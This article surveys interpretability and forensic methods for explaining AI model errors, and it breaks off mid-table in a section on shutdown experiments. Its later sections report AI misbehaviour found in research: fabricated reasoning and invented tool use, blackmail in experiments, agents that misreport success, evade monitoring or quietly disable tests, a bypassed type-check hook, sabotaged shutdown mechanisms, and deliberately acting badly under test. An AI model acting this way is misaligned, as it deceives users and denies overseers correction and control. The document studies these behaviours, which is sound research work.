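The last-digit path uses features that work like a memorised table of sums, in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it wrote that it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The researchers also traced how Claude produced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as when it was given the sum alone, so being asked by a person had not made it switch to the school method.

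Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing parts of them. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path and left the approximate one mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" fit less well, giving 91 when the same logic predicts 92. Still, the tests support the idea that the model works out the rough size and the last digit separately. The graph is incomplete, so the method may have missed a carrying step.

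Lindsey and colleagues note that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add by whatever method worked in training. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people, who explained their own behavior with familiar theories of cause and effect. Claude's explanation accurately describes how to add 36 and 59.

The model's explanation would still mislead someone investigating an error. If the model answered 85, they would suspect that it had failed to carry the 1. The graph has no carrying step, so the more likely fault would be an estimate about ten too low.

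The same features turned up in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model predicted 1995 as its year of publication partly by adding the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A model can therefore get a citation's date wrong by adding incorrectly rather than by misremembering the date.

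### Inventing facts about a familiar name

To find out why models often make up facts, Lindsey and colleagues compared how Claude handled a famous name and an unknown one. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude said it could not find a record of such a person. In the graph, "can't answer" features promoted this reply, and they seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked Claude a question. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball".

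This suggests that Claude will make something up if the "known answer" features activate by mistake. When the researchers activated them for the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The researchers then examined an error that occurred without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude had apparently answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it couldn't name a paper he had written. Its guess was sensible, since Karpathy and the paper are both well known in the same field.

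The investigator can therefore ask separately why the model answered at all and why it gave this particular answer. Better information about Karpathy's papers would correct the answer, but only for Karpathy. The evidence for the mechanism is incomplete, though. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to change many features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect.

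### Working backwards from a hint

In another experiment, researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4.

Claude's written steps go from the cosine to the answer, but the graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's suggested answer of 4. Features for that 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated a feature for "4 divided by 5", which produced 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing any of these features made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently ended at the new one.

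An easier problem, used for comparison, required Claude to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Claude finding the square root of 64, as its written steps implied, and Claude reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

When Claude had to find a cosine without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation and concluded that it was probably guessing.

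Hint tests based on text alone can show that a suggestion changed an answer, but not how. Here the graph showed the influence at a single line, the value of the cosine, but not why Claude used the hint. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, and someone investigating an unexplained error often doesn't.

### Failures on standard tests

The Anthropic researchers chose short prompts for their cases. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead collected 926 failures by small open models on four standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the model went wrong and an alternative that would have led it to a correct answer. They then traced the logit difference between the two tokens back through the layers to the prompt. They needed no transcoder because they worked on the original model, but they traced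 whole activations rather than separate features.

The first step ruled out most of the failures, because the researchers required that swapping in the alternative token actually lead to a correct result:

| Benchmark | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 265 | 20.8% |
| Agent tasks (GAIA2) | 300 | 17.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 91 | 40.7% |
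| Coding (EvalPlus) | 270 | 19.6% |

That left about 200 cases. On every benchmark except mathematics, scores for the input tokens were enough to suggest an explanation for most of them. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction did not make that model less likely to write a comma, but it clearly had that effect in a larger model that avoided the mistake.

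The graph helped in some cases where the input scores were unclear. In one case, a model had already repeated a request, as instructed, and should have begun its answer with the symbol "<<". Instead it wrote "First", a word from the instructions about repeating the request. The logit difference was 5.25, so "First" was about 190 times as likely as the correct symbol. The influence of "<<" was briefly stronger at layer 16, but later layers added more support for "First".

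Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, one model correctly began the value of 1.0175 to the power of 20 as 1.4 but gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues think that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons.

Two of the researchers judged by eye whether each result explained the failure, so they could have accepted a pattern of scores that looked plausible but didn't show the real cause. In a separate test, masking about two of the highest-scoring input tokens was enough to make the model drop the wrong token, which gives some reassurance about the scores. For an ordinary error, it makes sense to score the inputs first and trace the internal steps only if the scores leave the cause unclear.

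### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, so the results show that these mechanisms exist in the model but not how common they are.

Error terms are one reason for the failures, because they influence other parts of the graph but have no explanation of their own. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. Error terms account for more of the influence when the text is unusual. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, the graph was almost entirely error terms, and the researchers couldn't tell what had made Claude refuse.

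Holding the attention weights fixed leaves another large gap. The researchers asked Claude when the Second World War ended and offered three years, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that Claude answered "B" because of a feature that was active on the text after "(B)". It did not show how Claude had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention. A graph of a wrong multiple-choice answer could leave out the same step.

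By default, a graph also shows only active features, but a model can err because a feature was inactive. Claude named a false paper partly because its "can't answer" features were too weak. The researchers knew to look for those features because they had compared the questions about Jordan and Batkin. A contrasting prompt that gives the right answer therefore helps with graphs as well as patching.

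Feature labels can be wrong too. When the researchers checked addition features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on text examples alone. They had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detected a 6 and a 9 being added.

### Whether the replacement works like the original

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, and the original may work differently. For a small research model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The error terms correct such differences on the prompt under study, but the two models may still reach the same output in different ways.

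Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but they differed considerably more after further layers. Long chains of features are therefore less reliable than short ones.

Different replacements can also produce different explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement trained separately for each layer gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The longer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, but the shorter one did not. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if these features reinforce each other in the original model too, it is wrong about how the model works.

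According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers who use patching usually test only whether a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, not whether it is the smallest such set. Two investigators could therefore report different sets that both pass this test.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object more generally that a replacement could match the original model's output in every test even if its readable parts correspond to nothing inside that model. They accept that tests like the Dallas one reduce the problem, because the original model itself answered "Sacramento". They think some of the problem remains because the features the researchers changed still belong to the replacement.

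The tests are also fairly coarse, because researchers usually change several features at once and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. A successful test is good evidence that a group of features affects the answer in roughly the expected way, but much weaker evidence for each connection in the graph.

A finding from one prompt may not apply to others either. In Munigety's experiments, changing the wording or the names often left the name features active but substantially reduced their effect on the answer. An investigator who sees a familiar feature in a new error should test its effect again.

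### Labour, open tools and newer models

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimated that the work takes a few hours per graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. An agent's transcript can run to many thousands of words. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the slowest part. It measures what activates each feature and what the feature affects, then groups similar features. A language model describes each group, and the system scores the descriptions. The system recovered interpretable circuits on tasks that people had already analysed by hand. It also found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that had made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful advice. Changing those groups changed the model's behaviour.

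Outsiders can now make graphs of some open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, *circuit-tracer*, and a website for exploring the results. The library computes the contributions and lets users test the graph by changing the values of features. It works only with models that already have trained transcoders. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies circuit tracing to selected tokens in a model's written reasoning to help detect reasoning that doesn't match the internal computation.

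Šekrst and Geld describe a more recent error investigated at Anthropic. Researchers had rigged a tool to return a certain result, but a Claude model ignored that result and repeated its own earlier answer. A natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into English, suggested that the model was reusing this answer instead of the tool's result, and attribution graphs then confirmed it.

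## Translating internal states into words

Attribution graphs take hours to build, and someone still has to label their features. Three other tools turn an activation into words more directly, so an investigator can read descriptions of the model's internal state where an error occurred. These descriptions can accurately report what an activation contains without revealing what caused the error.

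### Labelled features

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few features, then rebuilds the activation from them. (The transcoders behind attribution graphs are similar, but they reproduce what an MLP does to an activation.) For example, the features active just before the shop's chatbot writes "60" might have labels like "time limits" and "returns policies".

As with the features in attribution graphs, these features get their labels after training. Training rewards rebuilding the model's internal states accurately from a few features, whether or not people can understand those features. Researchers can score a label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can score well by describing something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature represents, and such a label may fail on different data.

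### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions such as "What language is this text in?" about an activation placed in its prompt. Researchers train one on questions with known answers, including questions about a hidden system prompt and about the words just before or after the activation (Denamganaï, 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*).

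The question put to an oracle can influence its answer, much as it can when an investigator asks a model to explain itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated reason about memorable brand names. These oracles had only basic training, so better-trained ones may be more reliable.

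### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main proposal needs no question. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

- The activation verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
- The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. It keeps just the layers up to the one the activation came from.

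Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes the descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

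FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always produces the average activation, h̄, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If the activations' average squared distance is 0.12 from their reconstructions and 0.40 from h̄, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This training alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

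During later training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's choice of words close to what it was after this initial training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bogdan and colleagues used to compare sets of answers. The descriptions stay in fluent English, but their style comes from one model's guesses about what another might be thinking. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

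Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every position is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An investigator with a longer transcript has to choose which positions to describe.

### Three errors in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its internal states referred to Russian even at positions before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

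The model seemed to be treating weak cues as signs of the user's native language. The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found such data. This is good evidence for their explanation because the prediction was so specific, but only training without the faulty data would directly test whether it caused the replies.

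The second case is the rigged tool from the previous section, which returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The attribution graph confirmed that Claude was reusing its own answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active throughout the original problem and outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only where Claude gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user.

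In the third case, Claude repeatedly answered 48 even though its written reasoning kept arriving at 24. The researchers already suspected that Claude had memorised the problem with a wrong answer in training, and used the autoencoder to investigate. Šekrst and Geld list independent checks behind the paper's findings, including the training data for the Russian replies and the graph for the tool result, but they list none for this case. This case is therefore weaker evidence that the autoencoder can find causes.

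The descriptions also contained invented details. One said a text on Korean history referred to a particular chronicle, which the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right, and so were claims that recurred at several nearby positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for repeated themes and checking the resulting hypotheses by other methods.

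### Guessing the cause without the tool

Researchers often defend these tools as sources of hypotheses, which don't have to be reliable to be useful. But these three errors were among the behaviours whose causes Karvonen and colleagues had two Claude models guess from a description. Both models' training data predated the paper that reported the causes. They made five guesses each time, and the table shows how often the published cause was among them:

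| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignored tool result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeated wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so the details they chose may have made guessing easier. Even so, if a language model can guess the right cause in a few tries, a tool that only suggests hypotheses adds little. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always guess a behaviour's approximate cause within 10 to 100 attempts.

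The autoencoder did help choose between explanations in the Russian case, because references to Russian before the word "vodka" counted against the vodka explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an oracle's answer to a leading question, since the oracle could be guessing. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools can be valuable for generating hypotheses in other work, such as scanning many transcripts for unnoticed problems.

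### Predicting which edits matter

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether the tools help choose between hypotheses, using edits from their CHIVE pipeline whose effects had been measured. An AI agent read a transcript and a claim, such as that renaming max and min to a and b would change how often Gemma misdescribed the function. The agent then estimated the probability that the claim was true. This is a form of counterfactual simulatability, with the tool's output as the explanation.

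The agent could also query one of the three tools up to five times. It could read activations but not change them or edit the prompt, because either change would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The models studied were Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B.

These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the agent gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5:

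| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either. The researchers tried different numbers of queries and positions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the instructions for each tool, but none of this helped.

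The autoencoder's descriptions of Gemma's activations almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the agent saw an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour in only 3 cases (0.6%). Checking every position in the transcripts raised this to just 1.2%.

Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the suggested cause for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. But nearly all of this information was already in the transcript. The descriptions also made the agent more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

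The descriptions did help in some individual cases. In one, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a way to prevent compiler optimisation. The descriptions repeated that idea at every position and never mentioned the surrounding code, so the agent correctly concluded that Gemma would give the same explanation for the expression on its own.

The descriptions misled the agent when Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. They mentioned famous streamers, so the agent inferred that Gemma had picked a well-known name and that changing the default wouldn't matter. The descriptions may have been right about what the activations contained, since xqc is a famous streamer, but they didn't show how the name had got into the answer.

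### Implanted behaviours

These results contrast with earlier successes on models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One such model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, exploited biases it had learned about in the systems that score models' responses. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes and concealed the reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents investigating the model with a natural-language autoencoder could identify the root cause without seeing any of the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help.

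Karvonen and colleagues think implanted behaviours are easier to explain than ordinary errors because the training leaves traces unrelated to the conversation. If a user asks for an omelette recipe and the descriptions mention biases in scoring systems, that is an obvious lead. The cause of an ordinary error is often something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, which would appear in the descriptions whether or not it had caused the error.

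They also acknowledge limits to their result. They included only behaviours whose causes a prompt edit could isolate, and anyone who can make that edit doesn't need the tool. Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the highest possible score is unknown. They also didn't test activation patching or other interventions, which might have done better.

They see the result mainly as a warning about harder cases, such as working out whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. In those cases, an investigator has more reason to use these tools and less opportunity to check them. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that the advice to confirm descriptions by other methods is easiest to follow for ordinary behaviour, where the tool is least needed.

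### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld also argue that a successful reconstruction can't show that a description explains anything. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the listed words to produce the right activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be missing or false without affecting the score.

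In their terms, the first part identifies the state and the second characterises it. They compare identification to a witness's description that lets the police find a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did. Similarly, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas and could lead to similar reconstructions, but only the first helps to explain how a model got from Dallas to Austin.

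Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing true ones harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. This is some evidence that true claims improve the score more than false ones do. But the trend was noisy, and all the claims were about the input text. An explanation of an error depends on claims about what the model was doing with that text, which the experiment did not test.

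The score may not be very sensitive to facts about the text either. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims in the descriptions from a Qwen model's autoencoder with false alternatives. Replacing a claim made a detectable difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses some claims that do matter, so the true share is probably higher. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect, while masking their content words greatly reduced the score. The reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the general topic.

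Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction would be the same as before, but people would read the opposite of the original text.

The proof doesn't show that trained autoencoders develop private codes. Starting with supervised training ties words to their usual meanings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating descriptions into French barely lowered the FVE. But private codes did appear in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on small artificial examples.

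### Steering with an edited description

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments that change the model rather than measure reconstruction. In steering, researchers add a chosen list of numbers to an activation and see how the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced that list by editing a description:

1. Get a description of the activation at one position.
2. Change the claim of interest and leave the rest alone.
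3. Have the reconstructor turn both versions into activations.
4. Add the difference between them, suitably scaled, to the original activation and let the model continue.

They tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The descriptions at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". When they replaced the references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

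The edit itself contained the word "mouse", so it may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. Random changes to the activation had less effect.

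Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice, but not that it must have been a belief about rewards. The added numbers might work like an extra instruction in the prompt. They also point out that the support comes from the model's changed behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. Their objection therefore doesn't rule out steering as a test, and they recommend it for checking a description's claims about what a state does.

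Whether the state was a belief or a stored instruction may not matter much for explaining the even numbers. Reversing the state's content brought back the answer the user wanted, which is good evidence that the formula affected the answer through this state. It is less clear how often the method would work on ordinary errors, because the result depended on small details of the prompt and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

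### Better autoencoders, same gap

Better training might produce descriptions that do reveal causes. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes several improvements to a natural language autoencoder for Qwen3-8B. Its verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions. In a short final phase of training, a language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. When this reward was applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

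The improved version did better on most of their tests, and its claims about the text were more accurate. But it was no better at a task that resembles explaining an error. Qwen's prompt contained 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square marking each correct option, then one with the square marking a wrong option. As in other hint tests, rerunning the question without the square showed whether the square had changed Qwen's answer. Another model then read a description of the activation at the last square and judged whether the square had influenced the answer.

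Neither the improvements nor longer training raised the score on this test. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

Denamganaï found that a model's activations can contain information about whether a hint changed its answer, even when descriptions generated from those activations leave the hint out. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered questions accompanied by hints, such as a professor's opinion. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, distinguished answers that a hint had changed from answers that would have been the same without it, scoring 0.72 to 0.87 where guessing scores 0.5. The 1,095 descriptions from the same position covered the question and its topic, but none mentioned a hint.

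The two experiments used different hints and read the activations at different points, so Bazzani and Mossing may still be right about theirs. In Denamganaï's experiment, the descriptions left out information that the probe could use. The probe could use it because it had learned from cases in which rerunning the question had already shown the hint's effect, so an investigator who wants such a probe for a new kind of error must first run many counterfactual edits.

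### Reading a description of an error

If the shop uses an open model with a trained autoencoder, the investigator can start with the model's internal state just before the chatbot writes "60". The autoencoder's description of that state might mention a returns policy with a 60-day limit. This would be consistent with the outdated pages being the cause, but it wouldn't show which page mattered, or whether the chatbot had remembered the figure from training.

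As with logged reasoning, it helps to compare the descriptions from wrong runs with those from the same position in runs that correctly answered 30. The investigator can then test any theme found mainly in the wrong runs by editing the prompt. If there is no text to edit, they can steer the model with a changed description, preferably using random changes of the same size as a control.

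## Telling a mistake from an intended act

An investigator may know which part of a prompt led an agent to do harm without knowing whether the agent misunderstood its task. Suppose a company's coding agent deletes the code that monitors it. If the agent was only trying to make the program faster, a filter that holds back deletions until a person approves them will probably prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it may find a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection.

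Singh and colleagues give this example in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. They use the term "model forensics" for finding out why a model took such an action after someone has caught it.

### What the model knew

The essay uses two definitions:

- A harmful action is a mistake if the model caused the harm without realising it.
- It is misalignment if the model knew that the action went against the user's wishes and took it anyway.

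Whether an agent made a mistake or acted intentionally depends on what it knew, so the size of the harm isn't enough to tell which happened. For example, an agent can erase a company's records by mistake or knowingly skip a trivial check.

The action itself may not show whether it was a mistake or intended, either. The essay describes an agent that has to repay a friend called Thompson and sends the money to an account under the name "Thompsom". In one version, the agent has secret instructions to pay the wrong account. In the other, researchers take an ordinary run and change the spelling everywhere in the agent's context, so it makes the same payment in good faith. The researchers suggest using such pairs to test investigators, who should be able to incriminate only the first agent.

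Real cases can have unexpected explanations. Claude Opus 4.5 once invented web search results after researchers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. This looked like deception to protect the company, but the model had apparently taken the material for a prompt injection, which it was trained to ignore. Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool when that tool stopped working, but it followed the rule once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

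A third case is less clearly innocent. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs, and in 18% after researchers removed an instruction telling it to consider how its situation affected its ability to pursue its goals. The instruction had a large effect, but the model might still have known that nobody wanted it to blackmail anyone. The essay lists ten cases like these to show that suspicious actions often have harmless causes. The researchers picked the cases to make that point, so the list doesn't show how often suspicious actions have harmless causes.

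Logs sometimes contain more direct evidence that a model knew it shouldn't do what it did. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some of these agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them. A simple misunderstanding is unlikely in such cases, because the model's own objection was in its context when it acted. Even so, it may not be possible to tell from the log why the model acted despite the objection.

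### Testing a motive by its predictions

In *Model Incrimination* (2026), Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda propose a two-step protocol. The investigator first reads the logged reasoning and lists possible motives, then changes the prompt or the environment to test what each motive predicts. The researchers practised on six agent tasks in which models do something concerning.

Here too, a prompt edit is useful when rival explanations predict different results. For example, if an agent cuts corners to save effort, it should cut fewer when it has less to do, whereas the amount of work should matter much less if it misread an instruction.

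Investigators need an open mind in the first step, because a model's motive may not be one that a person would have. Singh and colleagues earlier traced a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 to its tendency to stay consistent with its own previous behaviour. The researchers had made up that behaviour and placed it in the model's context. The other models they studied didn't do this. If models stop writing readable reasoning, investigators will need another way to come up with possible motives. A tool that answers yes-or-no questions perfectly would not be enough, because the investigator has to think of the right question first.

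The researchers cannot look up the model's true motive, so they rely on agreement between independent tests. Suppose laziness and misunderstanding seem equally likely at first, and two tests each give a result that is three times as likely under laziness. One result alone raises the probability of laziness to 75%. If the tests are independent, both results together make the odds 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. If one flaw could have produced both results, the second adds little and the probability stays near 75%. Two versions of the same artificial scenario can easily share a flaw, for example if the model treats both as probable tests.

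### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

In one of the team's cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had a small coding job. It had to set up a software library so that a type checker would automatically examine the code before anyone saved a change. A type checker looks for places where a program uses the wrong kind of data, such as text where it needs a number. The model then had to add a small marker file and save that change. The library already contained a great many type errors, so the new check blocked the model's change.

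Kimi could fix all the errors or find a way around the check, which would violate the prompt. It went around the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks like "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and it sometimes argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers tested three possibilities:

| Possibility | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi was avoiding work | With fewer errors to fix, it should go around the check less often | The rate fell smoothly |
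| Kimi thought the errors should stay | In the third person, it should sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knew the user would disapprove | After a shortcut, it should more often choose a review too narrow to reveal it | It did not |

The first result is weaker than it looks, because changing the number of errors can change what the user wants as well as the amount of work. Someone who asks for a marker file may be happy to have three errors fixed along the way but not three hundred. A model trying to guess what the user wanted would therefore also take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors.

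The third-person question helps to rule this out. A model that thought users wouldn't want so many repairs should sometimes say so when advising on someone else's job. If this belief caused every shortcut and carried over to the advice, about 13% of the answers should show it, and the chance that none of 30 answers would show it is 0.87³⁰, or about 1.5%. But a model giving advice hasn't just had its own change blocked, so the question could miss a misunderstanding that arises only during the work.

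The two tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is fairly good evidence. The researchers conclude that Kimi tends towards options that take less effort. This makes the shortcut intentional but not necessarily misalignment under their definition, because Kimi might have thought the user wouldn't mind.

### Why finding no concealment is weak evidence

To test whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove, the researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. Only a broad review would reveal the shortcut. Kimi chose a narrow review no more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors.

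A model that knew it had gone against the user's wishes could still behave this way. It might not have realised that the narrow review would hide anything, or it might have been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal it. It might also have suspected it was being tested and chosen the option that looked more honest.

How much a negative result matters depends on how likely the test was to reveal concealment. Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Kimi knew, and a 20% chance that the test would show it if Kimi did. After a negative result, the probability that Kimi knew is 0.4/0.9, or 44%. If the test had a 90% chance of showing it, the probability would be 9%.

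A positive control could help estimate that chance. The investigator could tell a model to take the shortcut and hide it, then offer it the same choice of reviews. The test would be nearly useless if the model still chose the broad review. If it chose the narrow one, the test would at least work on a model that was trying to hide something, though perhaps not on one that suspected a test.

Suspecting a test doesn't always affect a model's behaviour in the same way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct, and substantially lowered it if the purpose was wrong. All six models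 did worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. The important question about Kimi is therefore what it thought the choice of reviews was testing, if it thought about this at all.

The essay also mentions Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and took that action on purpose. An artificial test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. A capable model trying to cause harm would probably choose situations where the harm could pass for a mistake, so the worst cases may also be the hardest to prove.

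### The dispute over shutdown

The best-known disagreement about a model's motives began with experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been told to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did this less often.

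The results suggested a drive to survive, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and a shutdown would prevent the model from submitting them. The model had two conflicting instructions and hadn't been told which took priority.

They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately.

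| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
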